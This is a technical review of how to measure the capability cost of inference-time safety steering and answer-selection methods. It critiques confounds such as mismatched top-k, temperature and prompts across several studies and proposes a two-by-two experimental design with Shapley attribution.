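In the text games, every agent chose from actions that the game's author had written, so a lower score had to come from the choice. In safety steering over sampled text, however, researchers sometimes give each method its own sampling settings. A comparison between two methods then mixes the effects of the steering and the settings.

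### Two top-k settings in one comparison

Hu and colleagues sampled from the 40 most likely tokens for best-of-N and chunk beam search, but from only the 10 most likely for token-level steering. Their own method, Sparse Inference-time Alignment (SIA), steers only where the model is uncertain about the next token, meaning that the entropy of the next-token probabilities is above a threshold. At those steps, a value model predicts the final reward V for each of the 10 most likely tokens, and SIA multiplies each token's probability by exp(βV), with β = 1. Below the threshold, the language model samples as usual.

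The value model was trained on about 117,000 answers so that its average prediction over an answer's tokens matched a reward model's score. The same value model picked the winner in both baseline search methods, best-of-N and chunk beam search.

Every arm used a temperature of 1, and the unsteered models also sampled from 10 tokens. Hu and colleagues explain that earlier studies of the search methods used 40 tokens, and that more variety should help methods that pick among candidates. This is a reasonable way to set up best-of-N, but it means that best-of-N and SIA were compared under different sampling settings.

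Setting top-k to 10 instead of 40 excludes the tokens ranked 11th to 40th at each step, which can matter over a whole answer. Suppose those tokens together have a 3% chance of being sampled at each step when top-k is 40. An answer of 256 tokens, the maximum length in these experiments, would then contain about eight of them on average, and only about one answer in 2,400 would contain none.

In most settings, steering about 20% of tokens matched best-of-8, and steering 20% to 40% matched chunk beam search with eight extensions per step. Hu and colleagues estimate that SIA needs about a quarter of the compute of best-of-8 for the same quality. This estimate could be biased in either direction, because a wider top-k can make the average candidate worse but can also increase the gain from selection. SIA gets 6.5 in the invented scores below.

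| Best-of-8 setting | Single draw | Gain from selection | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top-k 10 | 3.0 | 4.0 | 7.0 |
| Top-k 40, variety helps a little | 1.5 | 4.5 | 6.0 |
| Top-k 40, variety helps a lot | 1.5 | 6.0 | 7.5 |

In the second row, SIA appears to beat best-of-8 by 0.5, but it would lose by 0.5 if both used the same top-k. In the third row, the wider setting makes best-of-8 look better than it is. The single-draw score at top-k 40 would show how much the wider setting changed the average candidate, but the published base-model scores are for top-k 10.

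### What the mismatch leaves intact

The paper's central claim is that steering a few well-chosen tokens works as well as steering all of them. The mismatch in sampling settings does not affect this claim, since both versions of steering use top-k 10 and the same value model. The table shows average ratings from GPT-4o, on a scale of 1 to 10, for 100 harmful requests from HEx-PHI and 100 general requests from AlpacaEval.

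| Model and test | Base model | Post-trained model | Every token steered | Uncertain tokens steered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B, HEx-PHI | 3.27 | 5.61 | 8.11 | 8.17 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, AlpacaEval | 6.66 | 6.95 | 6.89 | 6.97 |
| Qwen3-4B, HEx-PHI | 6.63 | 8.84 | 9.56 | 9.34 |
| Qwen3-4B, AlpacaEval | 7.17 | 7.62 | 7.18 | 7.69 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, HEx-PHI | 1.53 | 9.04 | 5.49 | 5.33 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, AlpacaEval | 3.99 | 7.37 | 6.09 | 6.25 |

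Selective steering was slightly ahead on all three AlpacaEval rows and slightly behind on two of the three HEx-PHI rows. For Qwen3-4B on AlpacaEval, steering every token gained almost nothing over the base model, while selective steering gained half a point. Choosing tokens by entropy worked better than choosing the same share at random. This result also holds up, since those two arms differ only in where they intervene.

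The comparison with post-trained models is also harder to interpret, because the prompts differed. Both kinds of model used top-k 10, but the base models received a minimal prompt and the post-trained models received their usual chat format. A developer can still conclude that a steered Qwen3 base model was rated about as highly as its post-trained version, but not that steering alone made up the difference.

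Confirming SIA's compute savings over best-of-8 and chunk beam search requires an arm with matched sampling settings. Rerunning both search methods at top-k 10 would take the least compute, since it requires no more per sample than the original runs. Raising SIA's top-k to 40 would take much more, because the value model would have to score four times as many tokens at each steered step. The section on experiments that correctly attribute an alignment tax describes the full matched design.

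Hu and colleagues also combined SIA with best-of-N and compared it with ordinary best-of-N at equal quality. For Qwen3-4B, sampling time fell from 85.36 to 9.06 seconds, while memory use roughly doubled. The speed-up is hard to interpret unless both versions sampled with the same top-k.

Rerunning these tests with the same sampling settings in each arm would still not measure an alignment tax, because none of the scores is the share of questions answered correctly. A reward model or GPT-4o rated the answers in every test, including TruthfulQA.

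### Value-filtered decoding

Steering can also damage answers that were already safe. Einbinder, Davidov and colleagues (2026) try to limit how often this happens in *Selective Safety Steering via Value-Filtered Decoding*. They define V as the probability that the finished answer will be safe if the base model continues from the prompt and the text so far. The system draws a token as usual and accepts it if V with that token added is at least a threshold c. Otherwise, it draws up to 39 more candidates and takes the first that passes. If none passes, it takes the one with the highest V.

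If V were exact, the threshold would limit unnecessary interventions. Let p be the chance that the base model answers a given prompt safely. Among the answers that end safely, the chance that V ever falls below c is at most

c/(1 − c) · (1 − p)/p

With p = 0.9 and c = 0.2, this is 2.8%. With c = 0.5, it is 11%. The proof follows the ratio

S = (1 − V)/V · p/(1 − p)

which compares the current odds of an unsafe ending with the odds at the start. S begins at 1, and among safe answers its expected next value always equals its current value. A non-negative quantity with this property has at most a 1/x chance of ever reaching x, a result known as Ville's inequality. V falls below c exactly when S exceeds (1 − c)/c · p/(1 − p), and the inverse of that number is the bound.

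In practice, a small network estimates V from the language model's internal activations, and its errors can break the bound. Einbinder and colleagues therefore collect safe answers from the base model, record the lowest estimated value in each, and choose c so that slightly less than a share α of these minimums lie below it. The system then intervenes on at most a share α of safe answers on average, however poor the estimates are, provided that new prompts resemble those used to set c. Poor estimates force a lower threshold, which lets more unsafe answers through.

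The next table gives results on two sets of prompts about harmful topics. Without steering, 84% of answers to HH-RLHF prompts and 86% of answers to BeaverTails prompts were harmless.

| α | HH-RLHF, harmless | HH-RLHF, helpful | HH-RLHF, unchanged | BeaverTails, harmless | BeaverTails, helpful | BeaverTails, unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 83.0% | 50.0% | 83.2% | 86.5% | 57.0% | 85.2% |
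| 0.25 | 89.5% | 47.5% | 63.6% | 85.5% | 55.5% | 69.2% |
| 0.45 | 93.5% | 45.0% | 44.2% | 90.0% | 56.0% | 48.2% |
| 0.65 | 96.0% | 43.0% | 31.4% | 92.5% | 51.0% | 31.0% |
| 0.85 | 96.0% | 42.0% | 12.8% | 95.0% | 47.0% | 15.0% |

The standard errors are about 2 points for harmlessness and 3.5 for helpfulness, so only the larger differences are reliable.

At α = 0.05, the filter changed 16.8% of HH-RLHF answers but did not measurably improve safety. The measured rate of unnecessary interventions stayed close to α, so safe answers accounted for about 4 of those 16.8 percentage points and unsafe answers for nearly 13. Only 16% of all answers were unsafe, so the filter changed most of the unsafe answers without making enough of them safe to measurably raise the score. At α = 0.45, harmlessness rose by about 9 points, but roughly two thirds of the changed answers were already safe.

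Einbinder and colleagues print three cases in which the base model's answer was safe and the filtered one was not. In one of them, the base model declined a dangerous request and suggested safe alternatives, while the filtered answer declined and then began to explain anyway. Filtering with an exact V can only raise the average safety of answers to a prompt, but changing an early token can still make an individual answer less safe.

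The fall in helpfulness also doesn't cleanly measure lost capability, because the judge's instructions count refusals as unhelpful and compliance with harmful requests as helpful. The helpfulness score therefore falls each time the filter works as intended and turns a harmful answer into a refusal. A capability test with harmless questions would avoid this problem.

### Shared candidates and different random draws

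Einbinder and colleagues matched their arms more closely than Hu and colleagues. All the steering methods used the same value estimates and up to 40 candidates per token, but the arms still differed in how they sampled. One baseline, ARGS, adds a weighted value to each token's probability and always takes the token with the highest total. At the lowest weight tested, 0.001, this is almost the same as greedy decoding, whereas the unsteered model sampled at random. Some of the difference between ARGS and the unsteered model could therefore come from the switch to greedy decoding.

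A related problem affects the finding that value-filtered decoding kept many answers word for word while the other methods changed every one. Another baseline, controlled decoding, multiplies each token's probability by exp(λV). V lies between 0 and 1, so at the weakest setting, λ = 0.2, this changes the odds between two tokens by a factor of at most 1.22. Even at that setting, none of its answers matched the original, but two ordinary draws from an unsteered model would rarely match word for word either.

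Value-filtered decoding can keep the original text because it draws one token first and draws again only if that token is rejected. This is an advantage for a developer who wants to leave good answers unchanged. But to measure how much the other methods distort the model, an experimenter would need a second unsteered draw to see how much the text varies without steering. Only differences beyond that variation would be an effect of steering.

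### When the candidates do not include a safe one

Sampling settings may have confounded the previous comparisons. Ghosal, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Recovery in Reasoning Models Is Only a Few Early Steering Steps*, changed what the model read as it generated and kept the selection rule the same. Their models reason in writing about text and images before answering. Their method, SafeThink, scores each reasoning step with a safety reward model. When a score falls below a threshold, SafeThink inserts "Wait, think safely" and samples the step again.

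To test whether selection alone was enough, they paused three models partway through their reasoning about adversarial requests. They drew up to 20 ordinary candidates for the next step and kept the one with the highest safety score. That score stayed below the threshold for all three models. When they inserted the phrase, the better of two candidates reached the threshold.

The scorer and the rule for picking a candidate were the same in both arms, so the phrase made the difference by changing the candidates. Without it, steering failed because no candidate passed the threshold. If each candidate had a 0.1% chance of passing, at least one of 20 would pass only 2% of the time. Each candidate would need a 3.4% chance for at least one of the 20 to pass half the time. If the phrase raised each candidate's chance to 60%, at least one of two would pass 84% of the time.

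A better classifier would not have helped here, but a much larger pool might have. The experiment also depends on the threshold being a fair test of safety. Ghosal and colleagues checked this on other responses, and GPT-4 judged about 90% of those above the threshold to be safe.

"Wait, think again" and similar phrases that didn't mention safety left the scores below the threshold, so an interruption or a prompt to reconsider was not enough by itself.

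On one model, SafeThink lowered accuracy on MathVista, a test of mathematical reasoning about images, from 65.20% to 65.00%. The drop may be small partly because ordinary mathematics questions seldom trigger the phrase. When Ghosal and colleagues raised the threshold from 0 to 0.3, accuracy fell from 65.0% to 61.4% for R1-Onevision and from 64.7% to 60.5% for LlamaV-o1. At the higher threshold, the method inserted the same phrase more readily, which they believe disrupted sound reasoning. The loss in accuracy thus depends on how often the monitor raises a false alarm and how much each interruption harms the answer.

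### Temperature and the safety score

A difference in temperature between arms can affect measured safety as well as measured capability. Larsen (2026), in *The Instability of Safety*, sent 876 harmful requests to four models with 7 to 12 billion parameters. Each model answered every request five times at each of four temperatures, with no truncation. A language model labelled each response as a refusal, partial compliance or full compliance.

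The middle column below shows the share of requests whose five responses did not all get the same label, averaged over the four models. The last column shows how often a single response from Llama-3.1-8B matched the majority label of its five responses, according to a second judge.

| Temperature | Requests with mixed labels | Single response agrees with majority |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7.8% | 98.7% |
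| 0.3 | 13.9% | 95.1% |
| 0.7 | 16.8% | 92.8% |
| 1.0 | 19.4% | 90.3% |

Some labels differed even at temperature 0, where the same prompt should always give the same response. Small numerical differences on the GPU probably changed some responses, and the judge was also inconsistent. For Qwen2.5-7B, all five responses were identical for 154 requests, but the judge gave mixed labels on 9 of those requests.

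Mixed labels make it risky to attribute a change on an individual request to steering. If an unsteered answer is harmful and a steered one is not, a second unsteered sample might also have been harmless. Mixed labels do not by themselves make a model less safe on average, since a response can change in either direction.

Randomness matters more when a test counts the worst of several responses. Ghosal and colleagues sampled three responses to each adversarial request and counted the attack as successful if any of them was harmful. If each response has a 10% chance of being harmful, the attack success rate is 10% when the three responses are always alike and 27% when they are independent. A higher temperature could therefore raise the reported rate by making responses more varied, even if the average response were no more harmful, just as more varied responses are more likely to include a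 correct one (the coverage effect).

### Why lower compliance may not mean safer behaviour

In Larsen's experiment, full compliance was lowest (3.0%) at the highest temperature. Larsen warns that this may be because the responses became less coherent and failed to engage with the request, rather than because random sampling made the model safer.

The judge had no label for an incoherent response. Suppose a model refuses 900 of 1,000 harmful requests at a low temperature and complies with the other 100. At a higher temperature it tries to answer the same 100, but 60 of the answers are too garbled to use. The judge does not count those as compliance, so the compliance rate falls from 10% to 4%, although the model refuses no more requests than before. Harmless questions would also get garbled answers. A developer would see better safety and worse capability, the usual signs of an alignment tax,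 even though the higher temperature had only made the model's answers less coherent.

This could plausibly happen with requests for copyrighted text, which had the highest compliance rate of any category at 45.9%. Random sampling can cause a model to reproduce a passage incorrectly even when it has not refused the request.

Sampling can also change the compliance rate without making responses incoherent. If a model has a 60% chance of complying with a request, it may comply every time under greedy decoding but refuse in clear language 40% of the time under sampling. For requests that the model usually refuses, sampling increases compliance instead. The compliance rate alone cannot distinguish this effect from incoherence. An experimenter could add a label for incoherent responses, count clear refusals directly, and run harmless questions at the same temperature.

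*CARE* (Hu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) reports a case in which harm and quality fell together because of steering strength, not temperature. The steering method was contrastive decoding, which subtracts the logits of a deliberately unsafe model from those of the model that answers the user. At full strength, it reduced the share of harmful responses from 12.28% to 6.55%, but the quality score of responses that had needed no intervention fell from 64.5 to almost zero. Some of the apparent gain in safety may therefore have come from answers that were too poor to be harmful.

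Their own system, CARE, steers only after a guard model detects a problem. It holds back the latest 40 tokens from the user while the guard checks them. If the guard finds them unsafe, CARE deletes them and generates replacements, up to five times, using contrastive decoding, ARGS or introspection. In introspection, the model criticises its own response and continues from that criticism. Like SafeThink's phrase, the criticism changes the text the model generates from. The table shows results on BeaverTails, with quality measured as the percentage of comparisons won against GPT-4o.

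| Intervention | Harmful, always on | Quality, always on | Harmful, after detection | Quality, after detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contrastive decoding, full strength | 6.55% | 0.01 | 4.57% | 49.63 |
| ARGS, full strength | 11.59% | 53.12 | 6.59% | 56.20 |
| Introspection | – | – | 4.53% | 55.95 |

At the same strength, contrastive decoding was safer and gave much better quality when CARE applied it only after a detection than when it was always on. The gain in safety therefore did not require the loss of quality. The cause of the lower harm rate is less clear, because the always-on version got one attempt while CARE got up to five more, with a guard to reject bad ones, and extra attempts can reduce harm even if the intervention has no effect.

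An experimenter could separate the effect of resampling from that of the intervention by having CARE delete the rejected tokens and sample again at the original settings. Any further improvement with contrastive decoding or introspection would then be due to the intervention. A temperature change, which Hu, Huang and colleagues list as another possible intervention after a deletion, would need the same control, because a second sample at the old temperature might also have been safe.

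## Selectors compared on one frozen pool of candidates

Researchers can compare methods that choose among finished answers by freezing the pool of candidates. They generate the candidates once, store them and run every selector on the stored copies, so any difference between two selectors' scores comes from selection rather than sampling.

### How to run the comparison

*When Many Answers Are Valid, Voting Fails* (Vaidya, Jerzak and colleagues, 2026) compared selectors on questions about cause and effect, such as which variables a researcher must control for. A program removed the grades and reference answers from the stored data before any selector ran, and restored them only after the selector had chosen a candidate. The researchers also fixed the tie-breaking rules in advance. To test smaller pools, they took the first 2, 4, 8 or 16 of the same 32 candidates instead of sampling again.

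The paper's own selector, CALVER, checks each candidate against the formal rules of causal inference. Its accuracy rose from 20.6% with one candidate to 57.9% with 32, while voting reached 32.5% and did not improve between 16 and 32 candidates. On these questions CALVER applies the same validity test as the grader, so the gap measures how far voting falls short of a nearly perfect checker.

A shared pool also reduces noise. Two pools sampled separately from one model differ in quality by chance, but selectors on a shared pool choose from the same candidates, so an experimenter can count the tasks on which the selectors differ.

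### Failures recovered and successes spoiled

Hu (2026), in *Oracle Gap and Signal Fidelity*, breaks a selector's gain into two parts, using the first of five candidates as the baseline. A selector can change the score on a task by replacing a wrong first answer with a correct one, or a correct first answer with a wrong one. All other changes leave the score as it was. Counting missing or unusable verdicts as part of the selector's behaviour, the gain is therefore

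gain = P(recoverable) · c − P(first answer correct) · h

A task is recoverable if the first answer is wrong but another candidate is correct. The selector picks a correct candidate for a share c of the recoverable tasks and replaces a share h of the correct first answers with wrong ones. All five candidates are generated with the same settings, so the first answer's expected score is the single-draw score D. The selector's gain over the first answer therefore estimates the negative of the selection cost.

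The main test used programs that Qwen3.6-35B wrote for LiveCodeBench, with 2,888 pools from three runs.

| Selector | Score | Failures fixed | Successes spoiled |
|---|---|---|---|
| First sample | 72.33% | – | – |
| Judge from another model family | 74.31% | 175 | 118 |
| Tests written by a model | 75.03% | 80 | 2 |
| Judge from the same model family | 75.83% | 199 | 98 |
| Public tests | 80.47% | 235 | 0 |
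| Oracle | 84.07% | 339 | 0 |

For the same-family judge, the formula gives 11.74% × 58.70% − 72.33% × 4.69%, or 6.89 − 3.39 = 3.50 points. Correct first answers were six times as common as recoverable failures, so spoiling just 4.69% of them cancelled nearly half of what the judge recovered. The judge would have lowered the score if it had spoiled more than 9.5% of the correct answers.

The difference between this judge and the model-written tests was within statistical error, but the judge replaced 98 correct answers with wrong ones, while the tests did so only twice. A developer who must not damage answers that already work would prefer the tests. The tests did less damage partly because the system kept the first sample when no candidate passed them, which happened in 64% of cases.

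The public tests are those shown with each problem. If the official grading includes them, every correct program passes them, which would explain why they spoiled nothing. Hu treats them as a partial oracle for this reason. The public test results matched the official grades on 93.0% of candidates, compared with 53.1% for the model-written tests.

On GPQA, a selector could correct few errors. The first answer was right in 283 of 594 cases, and only 18 of the wrong first answers had a correct alternative in the pool. In 520 cases, all five candidates had the same answer letter. The same-family judge corrected 5 wrong answers but replaced 15 correct ones with wrong ones, which lowered accuracy from 47.64% to 45.96%. For the other judge, the counts were 6 and 20.

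The same-family judge replaced 5.3% of correct first answers with wrong ones, close to its 4.7% on LiveCodeBench. Even if it had fixed 59% of recoverable failures, as it did on LiveCodeBench, it would still have lost 15 answers and gained only about 11. A developer could have seen this risk before running any judge by grading a labelled sample of pools and counting the recoverable failures.

The choice of baseline also matters. On 750 pools of answers to hard MATH problems, the same-family judge scored 3.2 points below voting and, going by Hu's other figures, 1.9 points below the first sample. Comparing the judge only with voting would not have shown whether it was worse than no selection. A vote that grouped differently written but mathematically equivalent answers scored 4.7 points above the ordinary vote.

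### Models choosing among their own answers

A model that writes the candidates can also judge them, which saves the developer from running a second model. Agrawal, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Verification Beats Voting, If the Verifier Is Stronger*, tested this with models of 4 to 12 billion parameters. They stored four solutions to each problem and changed only the checker, keeping the prompt and decision rule the same. The checker was either the model that had written the solutions or gpt-oss-120b, a larger reasoning model. If the checker approved no candidate, the procedure kept the majority answer.

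| Selector | GSM8K | MATH-500 | JEEBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single draw | 85.1% | 51.6% | 20.5% |
| Voting | 88.5% | 56.4% | 24.0% |
| Model checks its own solutions | 85.1% | 54.1% | 21.8% |
| gpt-oss-120b, structured checks | 93.5% | 62.3% | 27.5% |
| gpt-oss-120b, free-form judgement | 94.1% | 66.0% | 36.7% |
| Oracle | 94.5% | 68.8% | 41.8% |

About half the problems in each set are altered versions of the originals, and JEEBench contains mathematics questions from an Indian engineering entrance exam. Self-checking scored 2.2 to 3.3 points below voting, but it did not score below a single draw on any test. On GSM8K, it corrected 18 wrong majority answers and replaced 57 correct ones with wrong answers. With gpt-oss-120b as the checker, the same procedure corrected 61 wrong answers and replaced 2 correct ones.

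Agrawal and colleagues attribute the difference to the strength of evidence needed to overturn a vote. On a development set from GSM8K, an answer with three of the four votes was right 77.8% of the time, and an answer with one vote was right 9.7% of the time. The odds differ by a factor of about 32, so a checker should overturn a 3–1 vote only if it is at least 32 times as likely to approve a correct answer as a wrong one. The small models approved 57.0% of their own correct answers and 36.5% of their wrong ones, a ratio of 1.6. For gpt-oss-120b, the figures were 86.7% and 1.8%, a ratio of about 48.

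The checker's instructions matter too. The last two checkers in the table are the same model with different instructions. The structured version had to quote the facts behind each solution and confirm every condition the solution relied on. On JEEBench it approved only 25% of the correct candidates, and the procedure usually fell back on the vote.

Larger models also have trouble choosing among their own answers. In *The Self-Verification Cliff*, Jain had models choose among eight of their own answers to each of 86 AIME problems. GPT-5.4-mini's pool contained a correct answer for 54.7% of the problems, but the model picked a correct one for only 41.9%. It recovered 36% of the available gain, and Gemini-3.5-flash recovered 43%. Using a stronger model from another family as the selector raised the score by 3.5 points over self-selection, and using a weaker one lowered it by 2.3. These changes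 amount to three problems and two, so they are weak evidence on their own, but they agree with *Mind the Gap* (2024), which found that the benefit of checking another model's answers grows with the checker's ability and shrinks as the generator's ability increases.

### Pools of 100 decompiled programs

*Rethinking Neural Decompilation* compares 18 selectors, along with a random pick and an oracle, on frozen pools of 100 candidates. The generator received either raw assembly code or a rough reconstruction from Ghidra, a conventional decompiler. In the table below, perplexity selection returns the program with the highest per-token probability under the generator, and execution-guided selection runs the candidates and compares their behaviour.

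| | HumanEval, Ghidra | HumanEval, assembly | ExeBench, Ghidra | ExeBench, assembly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random pick | 68.2% | 47.0% | 69.5% | 59.4% |
| Perplexity | 73.3% | 55.0% | 70.4% | 65.1% |
| Execution-guided | 70.8% | 51.8% | 86.3% | 75.4% |
| Oracle | 92.7% | 80.4% | 86.8% | 75.7% |
| Inputs kept | 634 of 656 | 640 of 656 | 774 of 1,000 | 428 of 1,000 |

The random baseline is useful because, averaged over the four settings, 12 of the 18 selectors scored below it. Most of those 12 compared a candidate's text or structure with the input. Execution-guided selection nearly matched the oracle on ExeBench, but it relied on known input–output pairs, which analysts of unfamiliar software rarely have.

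These pools mix six temperatures, including 0, so the random pick's score is an average across them. Text sampled at a low temperature tends to be more probable under the model, so perplexity selection may gain partly by avoiding the high-temperature candidates. Comparing it with greedy answers to the same inputs would show how much of its 5-to-8-point advantage on HumanEval remains. If the researchers divided the draws evenly among the temperatures, about 17 of the 100 candidates would be copies of the greedy answer, which would count as 17 votes but add no more coverage than one copy.

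The researchers' handling of candidates that didn't compile has a larger effect. They dropped every input for which no candidate compiled, and the selectors apparently chose only among candidates that did. A random pick from those is better than a random pick from everything the model wrote, so the random row probably overstates D.

Every selector is certain to fail on a dropped input, and counting these failures multiplies each score by the share of inputs kept. For ExeBench with assembly input, the oracle's score falls from 75.7% to 32.4%, perplexity's from 65.1% to 27.9%, and the random pick's from 59.4% to 25.4%. The ranking stays the same, but the gap between the random pick and the oracle shrinks from 16.3 points to 7.0.

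The paper's subtitle calls selection "the hidden bottleneck", which fits HumanEval with Ghidra input. Across all 656 inputs, perplexity selection misses an available correct program 19% of the time, and the pool contains no correct program 10% of the time. For ExeBench with assembly input, however, the corresponding figures are 4.5% and 68%, so most failures come from generation.

### Verifiers that solve the task themselves

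A selector's gain may come from solving the task, since a capable verifier can work out the answer and pick the matching candidate. *Selecting or Solving?* (2026) tests for this with multiple-choice questions about long videos. Qwen3.5-27B sampled eight answers to each question, and other models received frames from the video before picking one.

The study uses two controls. The first, candidates-only scoring, marks a verifier's pick as wrong if no candidate gave that answer, even when the answer is correct. This catches a verifier that ignores the pool, but not one that solves the question itself and finds its answer already there. The researchers therefore also had each verifier answer without seeing the candidates. The Selection Increment is the verifier's accuracy with the candidates minus its accuracy without them.

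On Video-Holmes, a test with 1,837 six-option questions, a single draw from the pool was right 55.6% of the time and voting 58.9%.

| Verifier | Answering alone | Choosing a candidate | Selection Increment, points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3.5-Vision | 32.5% | 51.8% | +19.3 |
| InternVL3-8B | 39.7% | 57.3% | +17.6 |
| InternVL3-38B | 47.7% | 58.6% | +10.9 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 54.1% | 62.0% | +7.9 |
| Muse Spark 1.1 | 59.4% | 61.9% | +2.5 |

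Phi-3.5-Vision has the largest increment, but it chose less accurately than a random pick from the pool, so its selection cost was +3.8 points. The candidates helped it because the model that wrote them was much better at the task. Picking at random, without watching the video, would have raised its increment to 23.1 points. A verifier's Selection Increment therefore depends on the pool, and a high one does not identify a good selector.

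A low increment can be a sign that a cheaper system would do as well. On the TempCompass test, Muse Spark scored 87.2% when choosing among the candidates, 8 points above voting. It scored about 1 point higher without the candidates, so a developer could skip the pool and use Muse Spark alone. Candidates-only scoring lowered Muse Spark's selection score to 83.3%. The same control cut GPT-5.6 Sol's lead over voting on Video-Holmes from 3.1 points to 1.8, which was no longer significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

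Agrawal and colleagues acknowledge that they did not run gpt-oss-120b alone on their problems. Half of the test consists of altered problems, which they included only if gpt-oss-120b solved them correctly. It would probably have scored close to 100% on that half by itself, whereas no selector can score above the pool's coverage. Their results show that gpt-oss-120b selects better than the small models do, but not that a developer should use it as a selector.

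### Oracle scores and lucky guesses

Coverage can exaggerate what a better selector would gain, because a large set of guesses often includes a good one by luck. Rahman, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Oracle Headroom Without Signal*, found an extreme case while estimating heart rates from thermal videos of faces. Their software made 168 estimates for each ten-second window, using different parts of the face and processing settings. An oracle that picked the estimate closest to the true rate had an average error of 0.91 beats per minute. The best single setting had an average error of 10.74, worse than the 8.61 from always guessing the average rate.

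These numbers seem to call for a better selector, but random guesses would produce a similar gap. Suppose K guesses fall uniformly between a and b, with the true value near the middle. One guess lands within a distance t of the truth with probability 2t/(b − a), so all K miss by more than t with probability (1 − 2t/(b − a))^K. Integrating this over t gives the expected error of the closest guess:

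(b − a) / (2(K + 1))

The software accepted rates from 45 to 180, so with 168 guesses the formula gives 0.40. An oracle choosing among random numbers would have done better than one choosing among the real estimates.

Real estimates are neither uniform nor independent, so Rahman and colleagues also used a null calibration. They passed signals unrelated to the true answer through the same processing and compared oracle errors at the same pool size. The oracle's error was 4.61 with 24 estimates from a person's forehead and 4.62 with 24 estimates from the forehead signal in a different recording. With white noise, it was 11.34. White noise alone would have been too easy a control because it lacks the slow drift that puts thermal estimates in a plausible range.

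The substitute recording usually came from the same person in another condition, so a similar resting heart rate could have made it more informative than a true null. The researchers also ran this control only for pools of 24, without confidence intervals across participants. However, the signals from the six facial regions had almost no positive correlation with the true heart rate, which supports the conclusion that the estimates contained little or no usable information about it.

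Multiple-choice tests have the same weakness. On Video-Holmes, eight random guesses among six options would include the right answer 76.7% of the time, and the measured coverage was 78.8%. The single-draw score shows that the candidates were far better than random, but some of the 20-point gap between voting and the oracle may come from lucky guesses without sound reasoning. Grading each pool against the answer to a different question would give a rough estimate of this luck. The problem is much smaller on AIME, where answers range from 0 to 999 and eight random guesses would include the right one less than 1% of the time.

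A null would also help interpret coverage that grows while accuracy does not. In *Diagnosing Sampled LLM Reasoning in Formal Geometry* (2026), going from 8 to 16 candidates raised coverage on a hard test from 60.32% to 68.93%, but the accuracy of the selected answers rose only from 37.87% to 37.99%. The added coverage could be sound solutions that the selector missed or wrong reasoning that happened to reach the right answer.

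### What a frozen pool leaves out

Comparing selectors on a frozen pool does not measure the capability lost in generating that pool, because every selector starts from the same D and the reference score R is not used. Suppose the reference system scores 80%, and a developer raises the temperature to get more variety, which lowers the single-draw score to 70%. If a judge then reaches 75% and a test suite 79%, the frozen-pool results would show gains of 5 and 9 points, although both systems score below the reference system. Hu's baseline has the same limit, because the first sample comes from the same settings as the other four.

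The share of pools without a correct answer does not measure the generation cost. *Aspect-wise Pairwise Tournaments for Test-Time Selection* (2026) reports that, on problems from the HMMT mathematics competition, 57% of GPT-5.2's pools contained no correct candidate, while the selector passed over a correct one in only 1.1% of cases. A better selector could therefore add at most 1.1 points. But the 57% may consist mostly of problems that the model would fail at any temperature.

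The selectors' gains may also change when the generator does. *Rethinking Neural Decompilation* includes a test on 1,000 programs deliberately made hard to read. With the original generator, execution-guided selection scored 79.5% and perplexity selection 58.1%, a difference of 21.4 points. After the researchers fine-tuned the generator on such programs, the scores rose to 88.8% and 77.1%, and the difference fell to 11.7 points. Freezing either generator's pool would have allowed a fair comparison of the two selectors, but the size of the measured advantage would have depended on which pool the researchers froze.

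## Experiments that attribute an alignment tax correctly

Experiments with frozen candidate pools don't measure the capability loss from generation, and changing the temperature under a single selector mixes that loss with the loss from selection. The next table compares what several experiments kept the same, what they changed, and what else they would have needed to separate the two.

| Experiment | Kept the same | Changed | Missing measurement |
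|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues; Orly and colleagues | Perfect checker | Temperature | An imperfect selector |
| Mujtaba and colleagues | Actions listed in each scene | Selection rule | A random chooser in place of the classifier |
| Ohashi and colleagues | Candidate translations | Pseudo-references | Other candidates with the same pseudo-references |
| Li, Cao and colleagues | Reward model | Temperature | Single-draw score at each temperature |
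| Huang and colleagues | Sampling settings | Pool size and reward model | A reference system at its usual settings |
| Hu and colleagues | Base model and value model | Steering method and top-k together | Both methods at the same top-k |
| Agrawal and colleagues | Candidate solutions | Checker | Score of the reference system |

None of these experiments tested both a random pick and an imperfect selector at each of two sampling settings. A full attribution requires at least those four measurements.

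### The two-by-two design

The experimenter samples one pool of candidates at the reference settings and another at the steering settings, then selects from each pool in two ways, at random and with the steering selector. Suppose the capability scores are as follows.

| | Random pick | Steered selection |
|---|---|---|
| Reference settings | 80 | 79 |
| Steering settings, with a higher temperature | 74 | 70 |

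The full system loses 10 points, from 80 to 70. When the temperature is raised first, the score drops by 6 points, and adding the selector lowers it by another 4. When the selector is added first, the score drops by 1 point, and raising the temperature lowers it by another 9. The temperature increase therefore accounts for 6 or 9 of the 10 points, depending on the order.

The two answers differ because the selector does more damage on the high-temperature pool. It costs 4 points there and 1 point at the reference settings, so the interaction is

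(74 − 70) − (80 − 79) = 3

Of the 10 points lost, 6 come from temperature alone, 1 comes from the selector alone, and 3 appear only when the developer uses both. In the identity R − S = (R − D) + (D − S), the settings always change first, so the selection term, D − S, is 4 points and includes the whole interaction.

The Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint result, averages each component's contribution over every order in which the components can be changed. Temperature gets (6 + 9)/2 = 7.5 points and the selector gets (4 + 1)/2 = 2.5, which splits the interaction equally. The rule extends to more components, but the number of measurements doubles with each one. Separating temperature, top-k and the selector takes eight cells and six orders. With only four cells, a developer who changed temperature and top-k together can attribute a loss to the pair but not to either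 one.

The Shapley value is useful for a one-line summary, but it doesn't predict how many points a repair would recover. Restoring the reference temperature while keeping the selector would recover 9 points, and removing the selector while keeping the temperature would recover 4. Their sum, 13, counts the interaction twice because either repair removes it. A developer choosing between the two repairs needs the original four scores.

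Averaging can even hide a change of sign. When Orly and colleagues raised Mistral's temperature from 0.3 to 1.0 on LiveCodeBench, the score for a random pick fell by 4.3 points, while the score for an oracle choosing from 512 draws rose by 23.1. The Shapley value would average these effects and credit temperature with a gain of 9.4 points, which is not its effect in either system.

An interaction can also appear when the selector judges unusual answers as well as ordinary ones, because a filter's gain depends on the share of correct answers in the pool even if its error rates are constant. The experimenter therefore has to match the pools on that share before attributing the interaction to the selector.

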